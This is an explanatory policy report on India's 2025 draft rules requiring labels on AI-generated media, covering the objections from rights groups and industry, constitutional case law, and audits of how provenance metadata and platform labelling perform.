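# Objections to India's 2025 draft rules on labelling AI-generated media, and the government's response

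## What the October 2025 draft required and why the government proposed it

On 22 October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules on labelling AI-generated media. Services that let people create or alter realistic content by computer would have had to label it, with the label covering at least 10% of an image or video. Large social networks would have had to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and then check the answers. Digital-rights groups and industry bodies objected, and the final rules of February 2026 dropped the 10% requirement.

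The draft would have amended a set of rules for online services and digital media that dates from 2021, known as the IT Rules. The government made those rules under an Act of Parliament, the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). The labelling duties applied to intermediaries, the legal term for services that receive, store or transmit other people's content, such as social networks and web hosts.

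### Safe harbour and free speech

Section 79 of the IT Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, a protection known as safe harbour. Under the text in Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), an intermediary must either only provide access to a communication system, or refrain from starting transmissions, choosing their recipients, and selecting or modifying their contents. In both cases it must also observe "due diligence" and follow the central government's guidelines. It loses the protection if it helped in the unlawful act, or if it learns of unlawful material and does not quickly remove it. Anand, Bhatnagar and Puranik (2025) explain in *Rethinking India’s Draft Rules For Synthetically Generated Content* that this knowledge must come from a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government agency. Intermediaries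 have had no general duty to search for unlawful material.

The IT Rules list what a service must do to meet the due-diligence condition. A service that neglects any item on the list risks losing safe harbour, and a court can then hold it liable for a user's unlawful post. MeitY could therefore create a labelling duty by adding it to the list, without a new Act.

India's Constitution also bears on the draft. Article 19(1)(a), as given in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Fundamental Rights*, gives all citizens freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) lets the state impose "reasonable restrictions" on that freedom by law, but only on these grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, national security, good relations with other countries, public order, decency or morality, defamation, contempt of court, and inciting someone to commit an offence. The list does not include falsehood or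 the general public interest, although Article 19(6) accepts the general public interest as a ground for restricting trade and business. It therefore matters a good deal whether a labelling rule restricts what people say or only regulates how companies run a service.

### What counted as synthetic

Proposed rule 2(1)(wa) of MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) introduced the term "synthetically generated information" (SGI), defined as information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true".

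Almost everything on a phone or laptop meets the first half of that test, so only the second half, that content must appear authentic, limits the definition. The definition excludes a cartoon dragon but covers a cloned voice and, read literally, a holiday photograph that the camera software has brightened. It does not mention artificial intelligence, harm or intent to deceive, and it does not specify to whom the content must appear authentic. Avasarala (2025), in *Draft Intermediary Amendments*, reads it as covering text as well as pictures and sound. MeitY has elsewhere used a much narrower description, in a reply held in the library of the Parliament of India, where it called deepfakes audio or visual misinformation made with AI "to dishonestly or fraudulently deceive". Rights groups and industry bodies both criticised the breadth of the draft's definition.

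Proposed rule 2(1A) then fed the new term into the existing rules on unlawful content. Wherever those rules speak of "information" that someone uses to commit an unlawful act, the word would include SGI. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates lists what follows: intermediaries must make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting harmful synthetic content, must take it down on a court order or government notification, and, if they are large, must apply the existing tracing and monitoring duties to it. This probably changed little. The government's own position, in Digital Terminal's *India’s Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats*, is that existing law applies whether or not AI made the content, and a defamatory deepfake was "information" already. (MeitY also amended the takedown provision itself, rule 3(1)(d), with effect from 15 November 2025. That amendment, which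 Digital India, a government programme, describes as adding safeguards to removals, was not part of the draft.)

A further clause protected platforms that take content down. Under section 79, a platform that removes some posts and leaves others is arguably "selecting" content and could lose safe harbour. The draft would have protected platforms from that risk when they removed material prohibited by rule 3(1)(b), whether as part of reasonable efforts or after a user's complaint. The clause covered only removal and disabling of access. Adding a label to someone else's video arguably modifies it, but the draft gave no similar protection for labelling, although it made such labels compulsory elsewhere.

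### Creation tools and the 10% label

The 10% figure appears in proposed rule 3(3), which would apply to any intermediary offering a computer resource that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or altering of synthetically generated information (SGI). The intermediary would have to ensure that every item carries a prominent label or a "permanent unique metadata or identifier". Under the draft, this mark must cover at least 10% of the surface area of the visual display or, for audio, come "during the initial ten percent of its duration". It must let people immediately identify the item as synthetic and as made with that intermediary's tool. The intermediary must not enable anyone to alter, suppress or remove the mark.

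In a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the label would have to cover 10% of the frame. It could be a band 192 pixels high across the full width, or a square in a corner about 455 pixels a side, which is more than two-fifths of the frame's width. The draft did not state how long the label must stay on screen.

The audio requirement is less clear. In a 60-minute podcast the first 10% is six minutes, and the draft does not specify whether the notice must fill those six minutes or only fall within them. Nishith Desai Associates take the stricter view, under which a ten-minute clip would open with a minute of disclosure. Avasarala writes only that the label must occur in the initial 10%. LiveLaw's *Government Proposes Amendments To IT Rules To Mandate Labelling Of AI-Generated Content* (2025) gives a third version, in which the declaration runs for at least 10% of the duration, and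 omits the word "initial". The grammar slightly favours the less strict reading, since "covering at least" applies to the surface area and only "during" applies to the sound. The requirement for immediate identification suggests a notice near the start but does not imply a long one.

Other parts of the rule are also unclear. It seems to let intermediaries choose between a label and metadata, the machine-readable data inside a file, but then requires whichever they choose to be visible or audible. Metadata is by nature neither, as Anand and colleagues point out, so intermediaries have little choice but to use a label. They also note that the draft gives no method for marking text, although its definition covers text.

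The larger uncertainty is whom the rule would have covered. An intermediary handles other people's content, while an image generator produces its own in answer to a prompt, which Anand and colleagues argue puts it closer to what the IT Act calls an "originator". Officials gave different accounts. Asked about OpenAI's video generator Sora and Google's Gemini, unnamed sources in ThePrint's *Govt proposes tighter rules for AI-content, deepfakes* (2025) said the obligation arises when someone posts a video and falls on the user and the platform displaying it. But the duty in Rule 3(3) covers "every such information" that the tool makes, whether or not anyone posts it. IT Secretary S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, later named the providers of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini among those the rules would bind, according to Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*. The government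 had still not given a general answer in July 2026, when a minister told Parliament that whether an AI service is an intermediary depends on its nature and functions, as the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

The draft and its explanatory note also differed on private content. MeitY's note limited the duties to public-facing material, and Indian Startup News reported them that way. Anand and colleagues found no such limit in the draft itself, which, as written, could cover a picture that someone makes and never shows to anyone. A court can use an explanatory note as guidance, but the note carries less weight than the text of the rule.

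### What large platforms had to do

Proposed rule 4(1A) applied to "significant social media intermediaries" (here, "large platforms"), which have more than five million registered users in India. Before displaying or publishing content, a large platform would have to require the user to declare whether it was SGI. The platform would then have to verify the declaration using "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated tools, taking account of the content's nature, format and source. If either the declaration or the check showed that the content was synthetic, the platform would have to display it "clearly and prominently" with "an appropriate label or notice".

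This rule sets no minimum label size; the 10% minimum applies to creation tools. Press accounts often merged the two duties, though LiveLaw distinguished them. *MeitY extends deadline for stakeholder comments on draft AI, deepfake content rules* (Nagar, 2025) applied the 10% figure to Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and X as platforms, and an agency report in ThePrint also described a 10% minimum for labelling by "platforms".

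Anand and colleagues give the example of someone who makes a portrait in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, with one application and posts it on Instagram. Rule 3(3) does not bind Instagram, which only hosts the picture, so the other application must apply the 10% label. If the portrait counts as SGI at all, Instagram must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer and add a prominent label of whatever size is appropriate. Had the user made the portrait with a tool inside Instagram, the same company would have had both sets of duties. The ban on removing labels covers only the intermediary whose tool made the content, so a host that stripped out another company's metadata while compressing an upload would not have breached it.

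The draft is less clear about how much a platform had to achieve. The main clause requires reasonable measures, so a platform could comply and still miss some unlabelled content. But an explanation at the end of the rule adds a responsibility "to ensure that no synthetically generated information is published without such declaration or label", which reads like a guarantee of results. A platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI in breach of the rules would have failed in due diligence and could lose safe harbour. Users faced no penalty for a false declaration, as Nishith Desai Associates observe, so platforms bore nearly all the legal risk.

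### The government's case

According to ThePrint, MeitY's explanatory note cited deepfakes spreading on social media as proof that generative AI can produce "convincing falsehoods", which people can use to damage reputations, sway elections, impersonate others for money or make intimate imagery without consent. Indian courts were already dealing with such cases. The Delhi High Court had ordered Google to remove advertisements showing a fake arrest of the spiritual leader Sadhguru, and the film actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan had sued Google and YouTube for 40 million rupees over alleged deepfake videos. Khaitan & Co's *Proposed amendments to the IT Intermediary Rules* (2025) also lists social media fraud and securities market manipulation among the matters before courts in the previous two years.

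A lawsuit, however, comes after the damage and usually needs a victim who can afford a lawyer. A label reaches the viewer with the content, and it leaves the content up. Krishnan emphasised the second point, saying "Whatever you're creating, it's fine" in Rediff's *Creators told not to restrict AI content, only to label it* (2025) and adding that people could make up their own minds once they knew it was synthetic. In an interview on the legal site TaxTMI, he called this knowledge a right of citizens and stressed that the government was not asking anyone to register or seek a third party's approval. The argument has some support in Indian law. Anand and colleagues, who criticise the draft, cite Supreme Court opinions that allow compulsory disclosures, such as ingredients on food and health warnings on cigarettes, when they help people make informed choices.

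Krishnan also said that enforcement would apply only to unlawful content. That is at least partly consistent with how safe harbour works, because a platform that loses its immunity over an unlabelled but lawful video has no underlying liability for it. However, the draft did not specify whether a lapse over one item would put the platform's protection for other items at risk, and a cautious company would not assume that protection was safe.

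The government argued that compliance was feasible because the rules would fall on AI providers and social networks, which Krishnan described in the Outlook Business report as large technology firms with the know-how to comply. The five-million-user threshold supports his point about size for social networks, though industry disputed whether anyone can verify declarations reliably. The claim does not hold for creation tools, because rule 3(3) had no threshold. A three-person start-up with a photo filter would have had to apply the same label as Google, if it counted as an intermediary.

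The case is also stronger for some harms than for others. A label helps a voter watching a fabricated speech or a pensioner watching a fabricated bank manager. It does very little for a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic video, because she needs the video taken down, which the removal provisions cover. A fraudster will not truthfully declare that a video is synthetic, and may well make it with software that runs on a private computer and adds no label. The draft's only new obstacle to such a person was the platform's own check, so much of the government's case depended on automated verification working.

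MeitY first tried a softer approach, issuing advisories in December 2023 and March 2024 that reminded intermediaries of their duties on deepfakes. According to Avasarala, the second also called for labels, along with broader measures such as disclaimers about unreliable models. The draft would have made labelling a condition of safe harbour.

The ministry first gave the public until 6 November 2025 to comment, a little over two weeks. On 6 November, Nagar reported an extension to 13 November.

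## Digital-rights objections on free speech, scope and legal authority

Four digital-rights groups accepted that deepfakes do real damage but thought the draft rules were a poor way to deal with them. They differed on what should replace the rules.

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital-rights organisation, objected most strongly. In its first statement, summarised in CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*, it called the proposals "well-intentioned but dangerously expansive" and asked for more time to comment. It added that a government report on AI governance, released earlier in 2025, had found existing law sufficient for malicious synthetic media. By November the IFF wanted MeitY to withdraw the draft. Its founder, Apar Gupta, said in a statement quoted by WITNESS that "a withdrawal does not mean abandoning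 the field", and he urged the government to write a new framework around the people such content hurts most. The complaint about time was fair, since the public had only 22 days to comment even after the extension. The government's own 2014 consultation policy calls for at least 30, as the lawyer Shivam Jadaun notes in Bar and Bench's *Twin amendments to India’s IT Rules*.

SFLC.in, an Indian legal-services group, wanted rules aimed at particular harms. Its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* cite as a model an advisory that the Election Commission issued two days after the draft. The advisory directs parties and candidates to label synthetic campaign material, to take down unlawful impersonations within three hours of noticing them or receiving a report, and to keep records of who made each item and when. It is narrower than the draft rules, but it applies to parties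 and candidates the Commission can already identify. That approach is harder to apply to a fraudster who clones a bank manager's voice, because a regulator doesn't know in advance who the fraudster is.

WITNESS, an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, responded to the draft clause by clause but maintained that India needed a separate law on AI transparency. Its *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025) proposes a new definition and would replace the 10% label with smaller marks, such as icons, backed by provenance metadata. This metadata records how someone made or edited a file and would use open standards such as C2PA. WITNESS also asked MeitY to delete proposed rule 2(1A), which would bring synthetic content under the rules on unlawful material, arguing that Indian law on defamation, fraud and sexual exploitation can already deal with such material.

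IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, thought the draft asked too little of platforms, because harm often comes from how fast a video spreads and a label does not change the recommendation algorithm. Its *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025) asks for "circuit breakers" to slow harmful synthetic posts, limits on what repeat offenders can post and earn, audits of recommendation algorithms, and trained human moderators. It also calls for a separate AI law. These requests are in tension with those of the other groups, because a platform has to find harmful posts before it can slow them. IT for Change accepts automated detection but wants people to review the results, partly to protect dissenting and marginalised speakers from malicious complaints.

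### What the definition would have caught

Industry sided with the rights groups on the definition. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), which represents social media and internet companies, called the definition "vague and highly subjective" (Aryan, 2025, *AI content norms unimplementable*). Cases are the easiest way to see how much the words "reasonably appears to be authentic or true" exclude.

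Read literally, the definition covers a colour-corrected photograph, one of the IAMAI's own examples, because someone has altered it by computer and it looks authentic. The more faithful an edit is to the original scene, the more clearly it meets the definition, which is the reverse of what a rule against deepfakes needs. BSA, a business software trade association whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives cropping, resizing, noise removal, video compression and text summaries as further examples in its *Comments on the Draft Amendments* (2025). Platforms compress nearly every video that people upload, so if compression counts, almost every video needs a label and viewers learn nothing from the label.

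The best reply to this objection is that a court might well limit the definition to false appearances, because "appears to be authentic" can imply that the thing is not authentic, and MeitY's explanatory note was about deepfakes. But a platform's lawyers have to decide what to label long before a court rules, and the risk of losing safe harbour gives them strong reason to assume the wider meaning.

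AI-translated video is a harder case. Suppose a doctor records health advice in Hindi, and software produces a Tamil version with her cloned voice and matching lip movements. The advice is accurate, but viewers would think she had spoken those words in Tamil when she hadn't. The draft covers this video, with some justification. Read literally, it would also cover the original recording with Tamil subtitles added by software, even though a label would disclose nothing that viewers couldn't already see.

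The draft covers only content that reasonably appears authentic, which excludes obvious parody such as a video of a minister riding a tiger across the moon. The IFF therefore overstated its case when it listed parody as covered without separating obvious parody from the realistic kind. The IAMAI also cited satire and stylised content as inauthentic by design and deceiving nobody, but the draft's test already gives the right answer for the obvious kind. The draft does cover a realistic satirical deepfake, such as one of a minister calmly announcing a tax on complaints. Satirists will object that a banner saying "synthetic" ruins the joke, and the government can answer that people forward such clips to relatives who believe them.

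WITNESS proposed limiting the definition to content that software produces or substantially changes in a way that affects what the content conveys and is intended or "reasonably likely" to deceive users about its origin or authenticity. Restoration, assisted editing, translation and captioning would be exempt unless they changed the meaning or were likely to deceive. Satire, art and journalism that "clearly communicate their context" would also be exempt.

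This wording exempts the photograph and the subtitles, but it helps the other two cases less than it seems to. The doctor's cloned voice is a translation, but it may still mislead viewers about what she recorded. The deadpan satirist is exempt only if the satirist makes the context clear, which is also a disclosure, although the satirist can choose its wording and size. BSA suggested similar wording, covering content "intended or likely to mislead or cause harm", with a further exclusion for content generated in business environments. That exclusion looks too generous, because an advertiser could fabricate a customer testimonial in a business environment.

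Both alternatives narrow the definition, which protects more speech but makes automated checking harder. Software can at best estimate whether a file is synthetic. It cannot determine what the uploader intended, and whether a clip is likely to mislead depends on its audience and caption.

### Compelled speech

The IFF's second objection was that the label would force creators and platforms to attach disclaimers to their work whatever the context. The think tank IGAP made the constitutional point more precisely, arguing in Storyboard18's *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship* that free expression includes a right not to convey a message the state imposes, particularly when the content is lawful and deceives no one.

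Indian courts have protected people from compelled speech, but on narrow grounds that are not much use to video editors who object to labelling. In *Bijoe Emmanuel* (1986), the Supreme Court sided with three Jehovah's Witness children whom officials had expelled for standing silent during the national anthem. As Supreme Court Observer's *To speak or not to speak* explains, the judges relied on the children's sincere religious belief and on the duty to sing having come from departmental circulars rather than a law.

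In the more important case, theatre owners challenged rules that made them show short approved films, such as documentaries, newsreels and educational films, at every performance. Manohar (1999), in *Union Of India And Ors vs Motion Picture Association And Ors*, wrote for the Supreme Court that whether a compulsory message violates free speech depends on its content. A message that "furthers informed decision-making" does not, but one that makes a person "carry out propaganda or project a partisan or distorted point of view" may. She gave food labels and cigarette warnings as examples of acceptable messages.

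The next step in the judgment gives the government its best answer to the IFF. Manohar held that because the film rules spread information, they did not restrain speech, so the court did not need to ask whether they fell within Article 19(2). A labelling rule that merely informs would likewise not have to be justified under public order, defamation or another ground in that article, as a restraint would. IT Secretary S. Krishnan's argument that labels let viewers judge for themselves comes close to the 1999 test.

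That answer to the compelled-speech objection is probably good enough for a fabricated speech by a politician, because the label is short, true and neutral between parties. The answer is weaker for other content. The food and cigarette examples were only illustrations, and Supreme Court Observer points out that the Supreme Court had not decided a case on either. The theatre owners did not object to the content of the approved films, which ran separately from their own, whereas the draft's label would have appeared on the work itself. Most importantly, the message has to inform. Labelling a colour-corrected news photograph "synthetically generated" suggests that the event never happened, which is closer to distortion than to a list of ingredients. The objection therefore depends mostly on the draft's definition, and a narrower one would leave mainly a dispute about the label's size.

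The case law gives the government a little support on the size of the label. In *R.M. Seshadri* (1954), the Supreme Court struck down a cinema licence condition that put no upper limit on the length of compulsory films. Supreme Court Observer treats this as a limit on how much speech the state can compel, although Manohar's account shows that the court decided the case under the freedom to carry on a business. The rules in the 1999 case survived a challenge on that ground partly because they set limits: about 2,000 feet of film and, in some states, a ratio of one to five between approved films and the rest. By comparison, a label covering 10% of a picture is not obviously excessive, though the draft made 10% the minimum and set no maximum. The Supreme Court has also stayed a ruling that struck down cigarette warnings covering 85% of the pack, but a stay does not decide the merits, and people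 don't buy cigarette packs for what they express.

A 2023 amendment to the IT Rules would have let a government Fact Check Unit identify false claims about the government's business, and platforms could have kept the posts up with a disclaimer. The Bombay High Court struck the amendment down in September 2024 without deciding whether compulsory disclaimers were lawful. A label about how a video was made is easier to defend than a government verdict on whether a claim about the government is true. Even so, Supreme Court Observer calls the Indian doctrine "undercooked", and neither side could be confident of winning a court challenge.

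### Monitoring and over-removal

The third argument is that the draft would have pushed platforms to restrict genuine content. Suppose someone uploads footage of police beating a protester and declares that it is not synthetic, but the platform's software flags it as synthetic. If the platform trusts the user and the software was right, it has arguably "failed to act upon" synthetic content, and the draft would have deemed it to have failed in due diligence. The draft provided no penalty for wrongly treating genuine footage as synthetic. It also required the check before publication, so a cautious platform could hold the video back. SFLC.in predicted that companies would over-monitor and "pre-censor" posts for this reason.

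Wrong labels on genuine material would probably have been far more common than wrong removals, though. The draft's remedy for undeclared synthetic content was a label, and a platform that labels a doubtful video keeps both the video and the user. That may not reassure the activists WITNESS supports, because an official-looking notice that footage is synthetic can undermine evidence of abuse as effectively as deleting it. Platforms would have had more reason to remove content they also suspected was unlawful, because the draft expressly protected those takedowns. WITNESS wanted that protection to depend on good faith and verified complaints, with notice to the user, a right of appeal and public reporting where feasible.

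The government could reply that the draft penalised only platforms that acted "knowingly". If that word also applies to "failed to act upon", a platform would not be penalised for honestly missing AI-generated media. But the draft also required verification, and once a platform's software has flagged a video, a complainant can say that the platform knew.

The objectors cite *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court decision behind the rule that a platform has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material only through a court order or a government notification. Jadaun argues in Bar and Bench that the draft replaced this standard with "constructive knowledge", under which the law treats people as knowing what they ought to have found out. The IFF relied on the same precedent in its November submission, according to its later statement in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital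 Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

The 2015 *Shreya Singhal* decision is an imperfect precedent because it protects platforms from having to judge whether content is unlawful, while the draft asked them to judge whether it was synthetic, a question of fact, and then label it. The draft also relied on the due-diligence condition in section 79, which is separate from the clause on knowledge and removal. But the draft still conflicts with the decision, because a platform that failed to detect a synthetic video could lose its immunity for that video without any court or official having notified it of a problem. It would then have to defend the content on the merits, which the decision was supposed to prevent.

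The Karnataka High Court gave a more direct reply in September 2025, a month before the draft. The social media company X had challenged Sahyog, a portal that government agencies use to send takedown notices. According to SCC Online, Justice M. Nagaprasanna held that the 2021 IT Rules differ completely from the 2011 rules that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Shreya Singhal*, and so need fresh interpretation. He added that platforms cannot disclaim responsibility for content when their own algorithms determine how popular it becomes.

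SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement* answers that only the intermediary rules have changed since 2015. That seems the better view on this point, because the High Court itself accepted that Section 79 is unchanged, and a ministry cannot avoid the Supreme Court's reading of an Act by rewriting the rules made under it. The Karnataka case also concerned notices from officials about specific posts, so it only indirectly supports a duty to check every upload. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that X has appealed, and JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) reported seventeen petitions against the 2021 Rules pending in the Delhi High Court. The Karnataka judge also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on Article 19, which protects citizens, so an Indian filmmaker would be a safer petitioner than YouTube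 in a free-speech challenge.

The draft also raised privacy concerns, because a "permanent unique" identifier in every file might help someone trace an anonymous video to its maker. It required the mark to identify only the tool, but an identifier unique to each file could be matched with the toolmaker's account records. WITNESS therefore asked for metadata that reveals the process and tools but identifies the creator only with their consent.

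It proposed that, instead of verification, platforms should preserve and display any provenance data that arrives with a file, without having to scan for anything else. This would remove most of the pressure to monitor, but it would also let through any deepfake from a tool that attaches no data. IT for Change had nearly the opposite concern about verification, which was that a platform could install a mediocre detector and then cite it to disclaim responsibility for harmful content the detector missed.

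### Whether AI services are intermediaries

The last objection is about whether MeitY has the power to make the rule for creation tools. A ministry can make rules only within the limits of the Act that authorises them, and the IT Rules govern intermediaries. Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act defines an intermediary as someone who, on behalf of another person, receives, stores or transmits an electronic record "or provides any service with respect to that record". Anand and colleagues placed image generators closer to "originators", which section 2(1)(za) treats as a separate category. SFLC.in goes further and argues that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude are not intermediaries because they generate content, so the government would have to ask Parliament to amend the Act.

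The text can also be read the other way. An originator includes a person who "causes" a message to be generated, which describes a user who types a prompt. The user could then be the originator and the AI company the provider of a "service with respect to that record". This reading works quite well for an application that brightens a photograph someone has supplied, but it is strained for a system that writes a thousand words from a six-word prompt, because almost everything in the record comes from the company's model.

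Being an intermediary also does not guarantee safe harbour. Even if section 2(1)(w) covers an image generator, its provider will have difficulty showing that it does not "select or modify" third-party information, as section 79 requires, because the system chooses every pixel. The draft's main sanction for leaving off the label was the loss of safe harbour, which would not affect a company that never had it.

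IT for Change feared the reverse, that if MeitY treated AI companies as intermediaries, they could add labels and metadata, claim to have met the conditions for safe harbour and deny responsibility for harmful output, even though their choices of training data and safeguards shape that output. It asked MeitY to expressly exclude their services from safe harbour. Strictly, a rule cannot extend an immunity that an Act limits to third-party information, so labelling alone should not have protected anyone. But a company in court would certainly point out that the government had regulated it as an intermediary, and an express exclusion would have easily prevented that argument.

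Some companies both host other people's content and offer AI tools. IT for Change would have regulated X's hosting of posts under the intermediary rules and its chatbot, Grok, under a new AI law. A legal analysis on Mondaq makes a similar distinction between "facilitative" and "integrative" uses of AI.

The opposition MP Manish Tewari asked the government whether generative AI systems and chatbots count as intermediaries with safe harbour, IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* recounts. He also asked whether it would issue separate guidelines for systems that generate content themselves. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, replied in July 2026, after the final rules had taken effect. He said that a service's status depends on its nature and functions and that the Act is technology-neutral, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*. He announced no separate guidelines.

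This statement of the law is hard to fault, and it rejects both blanket exemption and blanket immunity for AI companies. It also leaves each company to classify itself until a court disagrees. In the same reply, Prasada said that intermediaries must use technical measures to stop people creating unlawful synthetic content. That requirement makes sense only if at least some creation tools are intermediaries, but he did not say which ones are.

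## Industry objections and the evidence on labels and detection

Industry's main complaint was that companies could not follow the rules, even if MeitY had the power to make them. Aryan reported that the IAMAI called the draft "unimplementable" and warned of "large-scale disruptions" to parts of the digital economy. The association considered compulsory labels "premature" because the technology was not yet "reliable, interoperable, or privacy-preserving".

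The IAMAI also argued that the IT Act, the existing IT Rules and the criminal code already cover synthetic content, so the ministry should treat unlawful material the same way however it is made. This is largely true of fraud and defamation, and the government agrees that those laws apply. But none of them requires toolmakers or platforms to tell viewers that a lawful video is synthetic, and requiring this was the draft's main purpose. The argument is a good objection to proposed rule 2(1A), which mostly repeated existing law, but a weak one to the labelling requirements.

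### Business software, risk tiers and small firms

BSA, the business software association, wanted the draft to exempt companies that supply an AI system to another company that uses it to serve the public. Under that exemption, a bank that built a marketing tool on a licensed image generator would have to label the pictures itself. BSA also asked MeitY to drop the ban on "enabling" the removal of labels, because a developer might otherwise have to write labelling terms into every licence and police its customers.

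The bank is probably the right party to add a visible label, since it knows where the picture will appear. The case for exempting the supplier from adding metadata is weaker, because the supplier can build the marking into its system once instead of leaving every customer to do it. The EU's AI Act divides the work in roughly this way, as Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues explain in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Providers of generative systems must add machine-readable marks to all output, and those who use the systems to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they did, unless acting in a purely personal capacity.

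The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data-protection body set up by the technology trade association Nasscom, was more willing to accept visible labels. It proposed tiers of risk in which realistic impersonations, election manipulation and simulated financial fraud would need visible, persistent disclosures and provenance metadata, while satire that people might take for fact would need only a contextual label. Its top tier also includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, which platforms should remove rather than label. Applying the tiers would also require detection tools that DSCI calls immature, because a platform has to recognise an undeclared impersonation before it can apply the stricter duties.

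DSCI warned that fixed label sizes and compulsory audio notices would burden smaller platforms and creators most. Legal and policy experts who spoke to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, also expected high compliance costs. Neither BSA's submission nor DSCI's summary gives a figure for these costs. Printing a band across a picture is cheap, and the expensive duty, automated verification, applied only to large platforms. A small company with a photo-editing application would mainly have lost customers, because few people want to pay for pictures with a tenth of the image covered. Executives quoted in Rediff's *AI Rules Put Social Media Under Scanner* (2025) feared that pages would slow down and that users would move to foreign models that ignore Indian rules. The second worry is plausible, particularly for models people can run on their own computers, but it was a prediction by an unnamed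 executive.

Industry and the rights groups both disliked the 10% label, but they disagreed about what should replace it. BSA opposed any compulsory visible display, arguing that it spoils the content and that anyone with basic editing tools can remove it. WITNESS accepted icons linked to provenance metadata, and wanted developers, platforms and the companies that use the developers' systems to share responsibility for keeping that metadata intact. BSA wanted developers relieved of transparency duties when their business customers serve the public.

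### How provenance metadata gets lost

BSA and WITNESS both recommended the C2PA standard. When a camera or image generator that supports C2PA saves a file, its software records what made the file and when, adds a digital fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Editing software can later add a record of any changes. A platform can check the signature with the matching certificate and recalculate the fingerprint. If somebody has changed the picture since it was signed, the fingerprints will not match.

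The signature reveals tampering with the record but does not stop people from deleting it. A file without the record looks like any ordinary file, and platforms routinely remove the record when they process an upload and save a new copy. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that the download button in OpenAI's video generator Sora kept the metadata, but right-clicking on the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

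The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test run in the month MeitY published the draft. The newspaper made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried C2PA data, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the data. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

A few weeks later BSA told MeitY that the C2PA approach provides "secure, indelible provenance". The test shows that this was wrong about metadata alone. BSA added that the standard can combine metadata with invisible watermarks and fingerprinting, and some evidence supports that combination. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded AI-generated files that they had posted on social networks and found most of the original signals gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still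 detect. Google's tool reads SynthID, a watermark hidden in the image itself, so such watermarks seem to survive uploading better than metadata.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found security flaws in C2PA. They could replace a file's timestamp without detection, and the standard does not require checking software to reject certificates that the issuer has revoked. In one case, a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but months later one official checking tool still showed the signature as valid while another showed it as invalid. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until its makers fix these problems.

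These flaws matter less for labelling AI-generated media than for proving that a photograph is real. An AI company that honestly marks its output has no reason to forge a timestamp, and a platform only needs to read the mark. The danger is a fake with a genuine-looking camera signature, because a platform relying on C2PA might treat it as a real photograph.

BSA wanted the draft's requirement for a visible or audible mark deleted because it applied even to files with a C2PA record. Without the mark, viewers would depend entirely on platforms to read the record and show it to them. The draft's labelling duty for large platforms could have ensured that they did so, but the draft also let them strip other companies' metadata on upload.

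### What platforms label in practice

Several audits have measured how often platforms turn these signals into labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025 and again in 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and separately searched those platforms for existing deepfakes. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined search results on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland.

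| Audit | What it examined | How much carried a label |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI content among top search results | TikTok: 42% and 59% in two rounds; Instagram: 3 of 13 posts |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 AI posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest: 67%; YouTube: about 50%; TikTok: about a third; Instagram: 15 of 105 |
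| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 uploads (61%) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes found through searches such as "war" and "flood" | 14 posts (33%) |

The upload tests show how platforms perform when nobody is trying to deceive them. In the September 2026 test, free checking tools could find a signal in 15 of the 17 original files, yet the platforms still missed nearly four in ten uploads. IPTC (2026), the body behind a widely used photo metadata standard, attributes such failures to differences in the metadata each platform can read. In March 2026, Instagram seemed to read IPTC's own metadata field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google used.

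The IAMAI was right that the technology was not interoperable, but large platforms of the kind it represents could fix much of this themselves by reading both formats and keeping the data. IPTC's managing director said that these platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow". Results have improved since the consultation, from 33% to 61%, but the comparison is rough because the audits used different files and platforms.

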